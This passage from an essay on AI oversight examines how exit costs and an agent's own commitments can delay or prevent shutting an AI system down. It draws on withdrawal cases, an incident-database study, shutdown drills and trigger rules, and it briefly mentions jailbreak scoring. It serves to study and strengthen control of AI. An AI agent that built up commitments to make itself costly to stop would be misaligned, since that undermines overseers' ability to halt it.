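No government had ordered the first withdrawal, and OpenAI did not present it as a response to danger. The company had commercial reasons to offer fewer models, but also to keep subscribers who threatened to leave. Users who simply preferred GPT-4o would have objected even if switching had taken no effort, so the exit cost does not explain their protest. However, OpenAI also said that some users had needed more time to move their work, which is an exit cost in the strict sense. They had less left to move as time passed, and the second withdrawal was easier.

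| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Defense Department | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ordered the stop** | The US government | The president and the defense secretary | OpenAI |
| **Time allowed** | Less than five hours | Six months, later seven | None, then two weeks |
| **Replacement** | Older Anthropic models | Models from seven other companies | GPT-5 and its successors |
| **Likely exit cost** | Small | Large | Large for some users |
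| **Other motives** | Doubts about the danger, politics, a planned share sale | A contract dispute, politics, lawsuits | Subscriptions, the cost of offering old models |
| **Outcome** | Both models back by 1 July | Most work moved within four months | Back within days, retired six months later |

In all three cases, people mostly made themselves dependent on the system. Engineers built Claude into military platforms, and users arranged their work around GPT-4o. GPT-4o comes closest to a system that made itself harder to withdraw, because its manner was part of what people missed, but it didn't sign contracts or hire anyone. The cases are therefore evidence that dependence on AI can delay or reverse a withdrawal, but they don't establish that an agent's own commitments can do so.

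### Stops that nobody used

A larger set of cases might show how often people fail to stop harmful systems. Perez studied incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms reported to have occurred since 2003. Two AI models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules he fixed in advance, and he settled their disagreements by a set procedure. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it.

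| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The system was stopped | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| Nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology to stop it | 126 |

People may have left some of the 340 stops unused because doing without the system would have been too hard, but the study did not record their reasons. The same difficulty might explain some of the 506 cases of missing authority. One of these is COMPAS, software that American courts used for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend, although critics had documented its errors. Perez says courts kept using it because no institution was set up to review or withdraw it, but he also notes that they had made it part of their process. Replacing it would have taken some effort, and nobody has measured how much that contributed to its continued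 use.

The 80% figure also has limits. The database records things that went wrong, so it probably omits stops that prevented harm. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The number of cases with missing authority depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

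Agents were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler systems. This seems to be weak evidence against the idea that agents are harder to stop, because only 120 incidents involved agents, and about two-thirds of those were physical harms from machines such as self-driving cars and robots. Few of those machines would have had supply contracts to unwind. Perez also warns that his classification of autonomy is among the least reliable parts of the data.

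Aviation is a useful test case because pilots have a clear rule about when to stop. If an aircraft has descended below a set height and is still too fast, too high or badly lined up, the crew should break off the landing, climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that crews do this in only about 3% of such cases.

Going around usually uses some fuel, takes a few minutes and carries some risk, but these drawbacks seem too small to explain why crews ignore the rule 97% of the time. The foundation found that many pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and that managers did little to enforce them. Most unstable approaches also end in a safe landing, so crews' experience makes the rule seem too strict.

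If people decline to stop an agent this often even when the exit cost is low, the 340 unused stops are not evidence of high exit costs. A low exit cost also doesn't guarantee that people will stop an agent. A director who could stop the purchasing agent at no cost might still keep it running because nothing terrible happened last time.

### When an agent makes the commitments

Businesses run by agents are the best place to look for shutdown costs that the agent itself created. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco store, hired two workers whose wages would still be due if someone halted it. But Andon Labs guarantees their pay, so the store is a poor test of whether an agent's commitments can keep its overseer from stopping it.

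The AI systems that negotiate supplier deals for companies such as Walmart and Maersk work on a much larger scale. In a convincing case, such a system would have made binding commitments, and its overseer would later have found a serious fault but kept using the system only because switching would cost too much. No such case seems to be public. Few agents have had this much authority for long, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence against the claim.

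### Rehearsing a halt

An overseer can check directly whether stopping the agent is still possible, without waiting for a public case. Organisations should have a plan for an AI shutdown, as *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises, but an organisation can have a written plan without knowing whether it would work or whether anybody would use it.

The most direct test is to stop the agent and see what happens. Suppose the grocery chain does this at three stores for one week every quarter, warning its suppliers but not the store staff. In some drills the staff are allowed to question the agent after it stops working. In others they aren't, as if the model's developer had withdrawn it overnight. A script like Willison's can send the agent a request every minute and record when it stops responding. The staff must also check that the agent's sub-agents have stopped, since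 these may have their own logins.

The chain should measure recovery time in several ways, because the agent may stop long before the shops recover. These results are invented:

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until no part of the agent can place an order** | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| **Time until every open order has a named owner** | 1 day | 3 days | 9 days |
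| **Time until staff can restock fresh food** | 1 day | 2 days | 6 days |
| **Time until fresh food runs out** | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |

In March, the staff could restock with two days to spare. In June they had no time to spare, and by September the shelves would have been empty for five days. The agent obeyed every time, so testing only its obedience would not have revealed the change. The last row matters as much as the others because the stores have less time to restock if the chain has turned their storerooms into selling space.

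A drill can make stopping the agent look easier than it would be. If only three stores take part, they can borrow food and experienced buyers from the others, which would be impossible if the whole chain stopped the agent. Staff who know that the agent will be back on Monday can put off difficult work. The chain won't cancel real contracts for a drill, so it doesn't learn how suppliers would react. A drill in a quiet week in March also shows little about how the chain would cope at Christmas, or when several chains have to stop the same model at once. The chain can vary the season and the number of stores, but it can't reproduce every condition of a real halt.

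If managers keep postponing the drill because the stores can't spare the agent for a week, the chain should assume that stopping the agent permanently would disrupt them even more.

### Tracking the exit cost each month

The ledger of exit costs is more useful as a series than as a single figure. In the chain's ledger, the exit cost was 200 in March, then rose by 50 a month until September and by 75 a month after that. At the later rate, it would pass 1,000, the point at which no evidence could justify a stop, within a month of the last entry.

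The chain could set a limit of 300, which it would have reached in May. After that, the agent could make a new commitment only if somebody cancelled an old one or paid for a fallback that brought the total back down. A monthly figure also shows jumps that don't come from any single contract, such as when the last buyer who knew the old software leaves.

The ledger can miss anything nobody thought to list, as the defence contractors found when they had to search their own software for Anthropic's products. The chain can check the ledger by running drills. If the estimated cost of a week without the agent is 6 for three stores, and a drill costs them 15, the chain should distrust the rest of the ledger too.

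### Writing down what would trigger a stop

The director should decide in advance what evidence would justify stopping the agent. For the purchasing agent, the trigger might be two failed hygiene inspections among its new suppliers within three months. Writing the trigger down makes it harder to explain away each piece of bad news.

After the June dispute, Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A grocery chain could score faults in its agent in a similar way. The proposal covers when to begin fixing a jailbreak but does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing a model.

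A trigger can also become wrong as the exit cost rises. Suppose the director decides in March to stop the agent if a fault is more than 24% likely, the right threshold for an exit cost of 200. In September the estimate reaches 30%, but the exit cost is now 500. The director can follow the March rule, which loses the chain 235 more on average than letting the agent run, or raise the threshold to fit the new exit cost, in which case the rule no longer restrains anyone.

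To avoid this, the director should also use the trigger to limit commitments. The director has to keep the exit cost at about 200 to be able to stop the agent when a fault is 24% likely. If the agent proposes a contract that would raise the exit cost to 300, the director must refuse it, reduce the exit cost elsewhere, or openly accept that the agent will keep running until a fault is 33% likely. Whoever raises the trigger should sign the change and give a reason, so that the owners can see that the trigger has changed.

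No list of triggers will include every fault, and people may ignore the ones it does include, as pilots do. The chain should therefore record each time the evidence met the trigger and what the director did. If this happened six times in a year and the agent kept running every time, the owners should find out whether the trigger is too sensitive or the director does not intend to use it.

### Naming someone who is free to order it

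Several bills in Congress would require ways to shut down AI, but Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop and when it would be justified. A company can settle this for its own agents by naming a person and a deputy who can be reached at night.

That person should not have championed the agent and should not receive a bonus from the money it saves. When Anthropic declined to withdraw its model on 12 June, it may have been right about the evidence, but it also had a new product and a share sale to protect. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason influenced the decision. They would have less reason to question the motives behind it if someone without a financial stake had made it.

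An independent person may make the opposite error and stop the agent too readily, because they lose nothing by stopping it. The chain could let the named person suspend the agent for 48 hours without permission, and require a second person to approve anything longer. This works only if a 48-hour suspension does little harm, which the drills would test.

To test the arrangement, the owners could ask the named person to order a drill at a time that person chooses, without telling the director. They would learn whether the password works, whether the bank accepts the instruction, and whether anybody tries to talk the person out of it. Even if the drill succeeds, the same person might not act in a real emergency, when the director is furious and the evidence is uncertain. The owners could better predict that from what happened to the last person who stopped something and turned out to be wrong.

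Every quarter, the owners can also ask the director, "Would you give up the agent if switching cost nothing?" and then, "Would you give it up at its present exit cost?" If the answers are yes and then no, only the exit cost is keeping the agent in place. The director may not answer honestly, especially after choosing the agent, and may underrate the old system after forgetting how it worked. The owners should therefore also ask a buyer who remembers the old system.
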